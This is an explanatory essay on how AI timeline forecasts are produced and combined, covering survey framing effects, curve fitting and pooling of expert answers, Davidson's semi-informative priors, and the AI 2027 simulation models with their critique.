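*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey described human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. For high-level machine intelligence, the fitted curves reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years, and after 34 years among people who gave probabilities.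 Zhang and colleagues had found a gap of similar size in 2019, when fixed-probability questions, which ask people to name years, produced timelines 57% shorter.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, make it easier to see what happened. These are the medians:

| What is automated | Framing | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Fixed probability | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
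| All tasks | Fixed year | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| All occupations | Fixed probability | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| All occupations | Fixed year | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

For tasks, the fixed-probability group reached 50% after 20 years and the other group only after 40. These answers also allow a stricter test of whether people have settled curves. At least half of the fixed-probability group reached 50% within 20 years. If each of them had a settled curve, they would also give a probability of at least 50% when asked about 20 years. Because the survey assigned the framings at random, the other group's median at 20 years should have been about 50% too. It was 30%, and with several hundred people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

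The same inconsistency appears for much nearer milestones. For the automation of retail sales jobs, about 85% of the people who named years put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. About 85% of the people who gave probabilities should therefore have put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50% or more, but at least a quarter of them put it at 30% or less.

The conflict is milder for occupations, because all six medians could lie on a single curve without contradiction. The curve would have to stay flat at 10% from the 40th to the 50th year and then climb to 50% by the 70th, which would be an odd thing to believe.

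The psychology experiments suggest one reason for the difference, since fixed-year questions resemble the format in which people judge a given range. The task medians partly fit this explanation. The 10% and 50% points were 15 years apart when people named years and 30 years apart when they gave probabilities. But a narrower curve isn't necessarily an earlier one, so something else probably contributes to the difference too.

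One candidate is the treatment of "never". Asking for the year with a 90% chance presupposes that such a year exists. A sceptic can answer 0% to a fixed-year question, but has no natural answer here and may enter a huge number. In 2023 the *mean* answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of 164 respondents gave at least one. They left these answers out because they could not fit curves to them, which made the remaining forecasts earlier than the group's real opinion.

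The framing effect does not always show up in the middle of the curve. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about when an AI system would have subjective experience, again with the two framings. The median dates from the fitted curves did not differ significantly between framings. The raw answers differed more at the far end. The researchers' median answer was a 70% chance by 2100 when the year was fixed, but 2100 when the probability was fixed at 90%. The public's median answers were 60% by 2100 and 90% by 2075. Respondents to the fixed-probability version couldn't choose "never", and Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early.

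### All tasks and all occupations

Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations matters even more. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too. The curve for occupations should therefore never be below the curve for tasks, but in the raw medians it is far below. Researchers gave all tasks a 50% chance within 20 years and all occupations only a 10% chance within 40 years.

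Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ, but they mention two differences between the task and occupation questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which can't explain much unless respondents think such a disruption is very likely. The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

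The 2023 task question asked about machines that could do every task. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, instead contrasts full automation of labour with machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an older survey. This makes the gap look more reasonable than it is, because if the 2023 question had used that definition, much of the gap would be real disagreement about two different milestones.

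The same survey also used a third method, which extrapolated from researchers' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

These researchers may not have a curve in mind at all. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", though he still thinks combining the framings is useful. The purist seems to be right about the details of the curve. Most respondents probably work out an answer when they see the question, from a vague sense of "soon" or "not for a long time" and whatever the wording brings to mind, so a different wording could easily move the 30% quantile by a decade or more.

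Even a vague sense of timing is informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. Both shifts were statistically significant among people who answered fixed-probability questions. The wording had hardly changed, so it can't have caused the shifts. Changes between rounds with the same questions are therefore better evidence than the dates themselves.

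### What the newest surveys ask

The fourth round of the Expert Survey was published in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the 50% dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates are earlier than in 2023, but they are 56 years apart. The organisers invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. They think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey draws its sample.

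The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much more recent answers from a standing panel of experts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

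Splitting the question in two solves the problem of "never", but the headline year of 2050 is then a conditional median. Multiplying the conditional curve by 0.8 gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians of separate answers as one person's curve, so it is only a rough figure.)

Asking what the panel will agree on makes the question easier to settle, but it adds a second forecast, about other people's judgement. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel's first results, raised a related objection to its claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had forecast what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best description. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance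 that everyone will, but only the second is stating a probability of rapid progress.

The panel also answers questions that resolve soon, which could serve as seed questions. For example, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Several dozen such results, with full intervals, would provide strong evidence about the panel's calibration, though one provides almost none.

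In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a much simpler question before a summit on existential risk. They named the year with a 50% chance of AGI and, if they wished, the year with a 25% chance. The median answers were 2033 for 50% and 2030 for 25%. The survey defined AGI as the ability to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and several respondents said that including physical work had made their dates later. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel left physical work out and still gave a median 17 years later, so wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Selection may contribute, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of AI safety. The survey didn't ask about probabilities above 50%, so it can't show how much probability these leaders place on long timelines.

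The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* has the opposite gap. Its median respondent gave 2032 as a best guess for AGI and was 90% confident of it by 2040. "Best guess" could mean a mode or a median, but eight years is a short distance to the 90% point in either case. Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve had an earlier median, 2030, but reached 90% only after 2050. The experiments on overprecision give reason to suspect that the respondents' upper limit is too early.

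Some surveys don't collect a distribution from each person. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to choose a time bracket for AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The first three figures add up to 66%, which is the share of researchers whose single best answer was that AGI already exists or will within five years. That share would be the same whether each of them was nearly certain or guessing, so the running total is not a cumulative probability curve, though it looks like one.

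## How do a few answers become one curve?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, each respondent gives only three points on a curve for each milestone. To get their headline dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Both steps require choices that the answers don't determine. In his 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski changed some of these choices to see how much they matter.

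An analyst can't average a date from one person with a probability from another until she has fitted a complete curve to each person's answers. She could skip the fitting and report the raw answers if there were only one question in one format. The fixed years also differ between questions, with the last one at 40 years for tasks and 50 for occupations, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that later rounds kept for consistency.

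The answers also need cleaning. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one question, and the team removed those answers. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. It recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years.

### Fitting three points

Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and have a long right tail. Each curve has a shape parameter, which controls how lopsided it is, and a scale parameter, which stretches it along the time axis. With two parameters, an analyst can make the curve pass through two points, but usually not a third. For example, the median answers for occupations were 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 and 90% in 100. The gamma curve through the first two points gives about 83% at 100 years and doesn't reach 90% until about year 112.

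An analyst therefore has to decide which misses are worst. The survey team minimized the squared error,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is a probability the respondent stated and qᵢ is the fitted curve's probability at the same date. This measure treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve. When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three points, it often matched two of them closely and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One of Adamczewski's examples is a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%. The respondent had left a 10% chance that the milestone would take longer than 150 years, and the fit had reduced it to 0.02%.

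Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

Log loss heavily penalizes a curve for giving a probability near 0% or 100% where the respondent did not. Fitting a 90% answer as 99.98% adds about as much squared error as fitting a 50% answer as 60%, but about 26 times as much log loss (counting only the loss above that of a perfect fit). With log loss, the gamma curves still missed some points, but they no longer matched two points by missing the third badly.

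He also tried flexible curves, which interpolate smoothly through all three points. These curves match all the respondent's answers, but their shape beyond the outermost points still comes from the software rather than the respondent.

Squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski switched to log loss, flexible curves or other standard families such as the Weibull. He doesn't fully understand why, but arithmetic explains part of it. If a fit turns a stated 90% into 100%, that person's curve is off by 10 percentage points. Even if this happened to 15% of respondents at the same date, and always in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points. The choice of fit matters more to anyone using a single expert's curve, especially its tails.

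A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it makes a respondent who thinks AI may never automate all work appear to expect full automation very late. Averaging across respondents doesn't remove this error. Zhang and colleagues suspected that it was partly why their combined curve from the 2019 survey was so steep.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The second step, pooling, makes a bigger difference. Suppose forecaster A gives 10%, 50% and 90% chances of AGI by 2028, 2030 and 2035, while forecaster B gives the same chances by 2035, 2050 and 2090.

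An analyst can combine the cumulative curves of two forecasters, A and B, by averaging their probabilities at each date, which statisticians call a linear pool. On a graph, she draws a vertical line at each year and marks the point halfway between the curves. In 2035 A is at 90% and B at 10%, so the pool is at 50% and its median is 2035. She can instead average their dates at each probability by drawing horizontal lines. A reaches 50% in 2030 and B in 2050, so the median of this average is 2040.

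| Forecast | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| B | 2035 | 2050 | 2090 |
| Average of the probabilities | about 2028 | 2035 | about 2080 |
| Average of the dates | about 2031 | 2040 | about 2062 |

(The approximate dates for the averaged probabilities assume straight lines between the stated points.)

The 80% interval is about 50 years wide when the analyst averages probabilities and about 30 when she averages dates. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler showed that the two methods always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles, such as the dates here, gives a smaller variance. The medians can still differ, as they do here, because the distributions have different shapes.

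The extra width comes from the disagreement between the forecasters. The variance of a linear pool is

average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of averaging a pair of bell-shaped forecasts of disease cases. One forecast is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other is centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the quantiles gives another bell curve, centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of almost 13.

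One argument is that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles should depend on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a different way the world might turn out, the analyst should keep the disagreement by averaging probabilities. If the forecasts are noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, the disagreement is like measurement error, and averaging quantiles removes it.

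The spread in AI timeline forecasts seems to reflect both real disagreement and noise. Some researchers expect current methods to be enough for AGI and others don't, but part of the spread in survey answers is noise from the question formats that respondents happened to receive.

### Which pool is too wide, and which too narrow?

An average of well-calibrated forecasts isn't necessarily well calibrated. Suppose two people forecast the total of two dice, and each sees only one die. One sees a six and gives equal chances to every total from 7 to 12, while the other sees a one and does the same for 2 to 7. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their linear pool covers everything from 2 to 12, even though the two people together could work out that the total is 7. Over many rolls, the pool's variance is on average three times the squared error of its mean, so the pool is much too wide.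 Averaging quantiles works better here, but the resulting variance is still twice what it should be.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes this problem in general terms, along with ways to reshape a linear pool after averaging. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the pool's underconfidence depends on how much its members disagree. It also proves that an average of quantiles can be better calibrated but fails a stricter test of calibration, even when every member passes it.

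Disagreement can still help a pool. If two people guess 2030 and 2050 and the event happens in 2036, their squared errors are 36 and 196, an average of 116. Their average guess, 2040, has a squared error of 16. The improvement of 100 is the variance of the two guesses, and it would be the same whatever year the event happened. Krüger shows that, under a broad family of scores, a linear pool of whole distributions also beats its members' average score by exactly the amount of disagreement among them.

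Forecasters are often overconfident, and the extra width of a linear pool can help correct for this. Averaging quantiles has no such correction. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on 49 studies that had used seed questions. In 28 of them, he rejected at the 5% level the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate. If they had been accurate, only two or three rejections would be expected.

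The evidence is mixed. Lichtendahl and his co-authors found that averaged quantiles did better than averaged probabilities on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports a later study in which averaged quantiles also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging along a slanted line as a compromise between vertical and horizontal averaging.

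An analyst with a long record of past forecasts could try several angles and keep the one that worked best, but nobody has such a record for AGI. AI researchers are probably more like Cooke's experts than like economists, who forecast inflation every quarter and soon learn whether they were right. Since people's stated intervals are usually too narrow, averaging probabilities seems the safer default for long timelines.

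Averaging dates in large surveys is also impractical because one extreme answer can dominate the result. If one respondent in 400 answers "never" and the analyst records it as 100,000,000 years, the average date moves 250,000 years later. In a linear pool, the same person can lower the probability at any date by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

### The geometric mean of odds

Many forecasters prefer to average odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9. To pool n forecasts, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For 2035, A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the pooled odds are even, which is the same 50% as the linear pool.

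The ordinary average and the geometric mean of odds give different results when somebody is very confident. Suppose A gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028. If B gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If B gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average barely falls, to about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to 1%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, since 1% and 0.1% differ by a factor of ten, but only if such extreme answers should be taken at face value.

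*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using the same forecasts of 1% and 10%. It argues that if you don't know which of two experts to trust, you should average their probabilities. In the simplest case, each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, so the combined probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. This argument is strongest when exactly one expert is right, and weaker when each has part of the evidence, as in the dice example.

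In a review of timeline forecasts from 2022, Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from formal models, because each model rests on different assumptions and its weight could represent the chance that those assumptions are right. It combined people's overall judgements using the geometric mean of odds. Epoch AI warned that the combined result for the models depended on how much its staff trusted each one, and even more on the pooling method.

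The geometric mean doesn't work on the Expert Survey's data, because a single answer of 0% forces the pool to 0% and a single 100% forces it to 100%. At almost every date, some respondents' fitted curves are practically at one of these extremes. Adamczewski could avoid this only by replacing the extreme values with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean came close to the ordinary average. He considers those limits too severe, since the survey includes questions about people's 10% and 90% dates.

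### Taking the median instead

An analyst can also take the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, which limits the influence of outliers. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from many modelling teams, tried dropping only the highest and lowest probabilities and averaging the rest, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

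Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether he pools probabilities or dates. He suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. A person's probability at date t is at least p exactly when their p-date is no later than t. The same people therefore satisfy both conditions, so a majority for one is a majority for the other. With an even number of curves, the analyst has to average the two middle values, and the choice between pooling probabilities and pooling dates can matter again. With only A and B, the median is the average, so it gives 2035 one way and 2040 the other. In a survey of hundreds of people, the difference is usually negligible.

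The median can be a poor summary when opinion is divided. Suppose 45% of respondents are almost sure that AI will have automated all occupations by 2080, and 55% are almost sure that it won't have. The average probability is about 45%, but the median is close to zero. If 55% are almost sure that it will have happened by 2090, the average rises by about 10 points, while the median jumps to nearly 100%. The real answers for occupations look somewhat like this, with clusters near 0% and 100% for both 2080 and 2100.

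As a result, the median curve usually starts below the average curve and later crosses it. Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience. The average probabilities were 12% for 2025, 52% for 2050 and 62% for 2070, while the medians were 1%, 50% and 70%. The median makes the group look more certain than the average does, partly because it doesn't reflect how far the minority on each side is from the rest.

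Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's shape numbers and, separately, the median of everyone's scale numbers. They cited evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. Their combined curve was steeper than the one from averaging probabilities, but it reached 50% at almost the same date. The result is hard to interpret, because the two medians can come from different people and produce a curve that matches nobody's forecast.

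### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski's preferred version of the 2023 survey uses flexible curves and median pooling, and it merges the questions about tasks and occupations.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

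(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for occupations.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve, because it uses medians. Merging alone couldn't have done this, because an average of two curves always lies between them. In 2110 the original curves are at 80% and 50%, so an equal average would be 65%, but the median method already gives more than 80%. It also puts the 20% and 80% dates only 55 years apart, compared with 79 for tasks alone, even though the merged sample contains far more disagreement. A planner who read the combined curve as the experts' uncertainty would probably give too little weight to very late dates.

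Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that median pooling improves on the original averaging, which he calls a reasonable option. He is highly confident in the flexible curves, but they barely affect the result.

He is moderately confident in merging the two questions. He thinks they are two framings of the same question, and that readers who get two headline dates will mostly repeat the one they like. He also points out that earlier analysts were already merging fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differed by a factor of two. More people had answered the question about tasks (1,714) than the one about occupations (774), so he resampled the occupation answers to give both questions equal weight.

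The case against merging is that respondents may have been answering different questions. Besides the differences in order and instructions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or pictured employers actually adopting AI, although the survey asked only about feasibility. If so, 2073 combines forecasts of two different milestones and doesn't predict either. If the questions mean the same thing, the gap of more than sixty years is important evidence that the answers are unreliable, and a merged curve hides it. It seems better to publish the two separate curves and treat the merged one as a convenience for readers who will remember only one.

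### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

A plot of a pooled forecast can show three kinds of spread, which are easy to confuse. The first is each person's uncertainty about the date. The second is disagreement, or the differences between people's curves. The third is sampling error, or how much the pooled curve might have differed if the researchers had surveyed different people from the same population.

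An averaged curve combines each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters. If half of a group is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2100, the averaged curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2100. If everyone in the group instead thinks the two dates are equally likely, the averaged curve is the same. The second group agrees that the date is uncertain, but in the first group somebody is badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out who.

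The shaded band in the original survey plots shows only sampling error. The researchers estimated it with a bootstrap, as Grace and colleagues describe for the 2016 round. They drew a random sample of their respondents 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the averaged curve each time. The band contains the middle 95% of the results at each date. It narrows as the number of respondents grows, so having almost four times as many in 2023 as in 2022 should have roughly halved its width. Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band doesn't mean respondents' predictions had converged.

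Adamczewski shades only the middle half of the individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole plot. Within that half, the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated ranges from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Respondents don't seem to realize how far apart they are. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, only 10% answered "a lot".

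Experts also disagree about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics. A quarter of them gave about 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%.

Forecasters can agree closely on a median without being sure of the date. When 59 AI safety leaders were surveyed in February 2026, the middle half of the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance ran from about 2032 to 2037. That range measures how much they disagreed about one point on the curve. Kokotajlo's own 80% interval for a similar milestone, at about that time, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

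Many recent surveys publish only the median person's 50% date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of everyone's medians as the group forecast, which was 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the median expert's 50% date for many of its questions. These dates are points on median-pooled curves, whereas the Expert Survey's 2047 comes from averaged probabilities. Part of the difference between surveys may therefore come from the pooling method. A single date also leaves out each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Publishing the quartiles of everyone's 10%, 50% and 90% dates would show both with only nine numbers.

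## How do models produce timeline curves?

Modellers calculate a timeline curve from assumptions about how AI develops, whereas survey analysts start from people's stated probabilities. Modellers can assume a hazard rate for each year, meaning the probability that the milestone arrives that year if it hasn't already, and combine the rates into a cumulative probability. They can also simulate progress many times with different inputs and count how often the milestone has arrived by each date.

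### A hazard rate from 64 years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took the first route. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years.

He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes that, before the first trial, every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

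Davidson rejects this result, because the same rule would have given the field's founders a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. It also depends on how long a trial lasts. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. He therefore starts from a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N, and adds a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

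E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the special case where N = 2 and v = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate halves to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, because more virtual successes mean she was more confident in her first estimate.

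The remaining inputs are the year to start counting and the definition of a trial. With yearly trials from 1956, N = 300 and v = 1, the hazard in 2020 was 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. When v is 1, the yearly chances combine into a simple cumulative curve for the next m years:

F(m) = m / (N + n − 1 + m).

It reaches 50% when m = N + n − 1, which here is 363 years. Each further year of failure adds one year to the median wait.

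The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson chose it by looking at comparable efforts, such as scientific fields' attempts to build 11 ambitious technologies, which took a median of 75 years. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 but called all his arguments for them fairly weak.

He also tried counting a trial for every 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fit into a few years, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for AGI being impossible. His combined forecast was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1–18% for 2036.

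These numbers are now outdated. The framework deliberately ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI, which Davidson listed as a weakness, and forecasters in 2026 rely mainly on that kind of evidence. His point about past failure still holds, though. With N = 300, 64 years without AGI only lowered the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, so the absence of AGI by 2021 was not enough reason to think it very unlikely by 2036.

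### Simulating many possible futures

The AI Futures Project takes the second route, Monte Carlo simulation. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027, along with two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) describes the code in detail.

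The simpler model extends a trend that METR measured in AI's time horizon. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. One run of the simulation goes roughly like this:

1. Start in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Draw a doubling time at random, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Also draw the shape of the trend, with about a 40% chance that the doubling time stays constant and about the same chance that it shrinks.
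3. Draw the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central value was 10 years, and that of his colleague Nikola Jurkovic was 1.5 months.
4. Calculate when the trend reaches that horizon, and add some months for the AI to become cheap and fast.
5. Go through the period again day by day, letting AI speed up research as it improves, which brings the date forward.

The program repeats this many times with new draws. If the coder arrives by the end of 2027 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the cumulative curve is at 30% on that date.

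The other model, which the group preferred, starts with the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job.

### Why median inputs don't give the median date

Running such a model once with every input at its median usually does not give the median of the curve. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other, and each independently takes 1, 2 or 10 years with equal chance. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the run with median inputs gives a total of 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11. In five of the nine cases, at least one stage takes 10 years, which brings the total to at least 11.

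Setting each input to its median can give the wrong median date when several inputs are uncertain. If only one input is uncertain, and raising it always makes the date later, its median does give the median date. The result also depends on whether the inputs vary together. If the same obstacle would delay both stages, so that they always take equally long, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 20 years, and the median is 4, the sum of the two stages' medians. A forecaster who draws every input independently is therefore assuming that the inputs don't vary together, even if she never says so.

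The 2025 models drew their inputs from lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. As titotal notes, the median of the sum of two such inputs is larger than the sum of their medians. AI Futures Project now lists the "arrival date with median parameters" separately from the median and the mode.

Written scenarios can go wrong in a similar way. A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* had heard Kokotajlo describe repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The commenter objects that this method puts the finish too early when each step is more likely to run far over its expected time than far under it.

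### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal's main objection is to the version of the trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, then infinitely many doublings take only

T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … = 10T₀.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long the trend takes to reach Lifland's requirement of 10 working years, not counting any speed-up of research by AI.

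| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Dividing the starting horizon by 60 billion adds more than 13 years to the first forecast but only 8 months to the second. When a Reddit user made this change in the actual code, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

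The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the original version kept it fixed in every run that used this shape. A Monte Carlo simulation reflects uncertainty only about the inputs that it varies.

METR's data don't determine the curve's shape either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

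The code also had problems. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, it implied that AI had slowed research to about 0.6 times its normal speed that year, although Jurkovic believed AI tools had sped it up slightly. In the preferred model, the group had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered by hand.

The group traced the backward error to a bug. Lifland wanted AI's effect on research speed to grow from a factor of about 1.1 to 8.5 over the simulation. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. He had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part of each number above 1, which gives a factor of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median about 9 months later. All the corrections and improvements together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median in Lifland's version of the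 simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group still defended the faster-than-exponential trend, however, and said that its original weight of 45% had been too low. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of progress, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. The group answered the point about 15 nanoseconds by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is.

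This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it means that users can't sensibly change one input without changing the other. The argument about infinite horizons is also stronger evidence that the trend will bend than of when it will. Lifland's intuition was that it would bend noticeably at tasks of weeks to months, and he thought the chosen curve was too aggressive for shorter tasks.

### From time horizons to uplift

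In December 2025 the group replaced both models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old models had, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. The new model simulates AI automating coding, then automating "research taste" (the skill of choosing what to investigate), and finally improving itself. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power and software improvements. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

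The model is still complicated. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simpler one based on it, which has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

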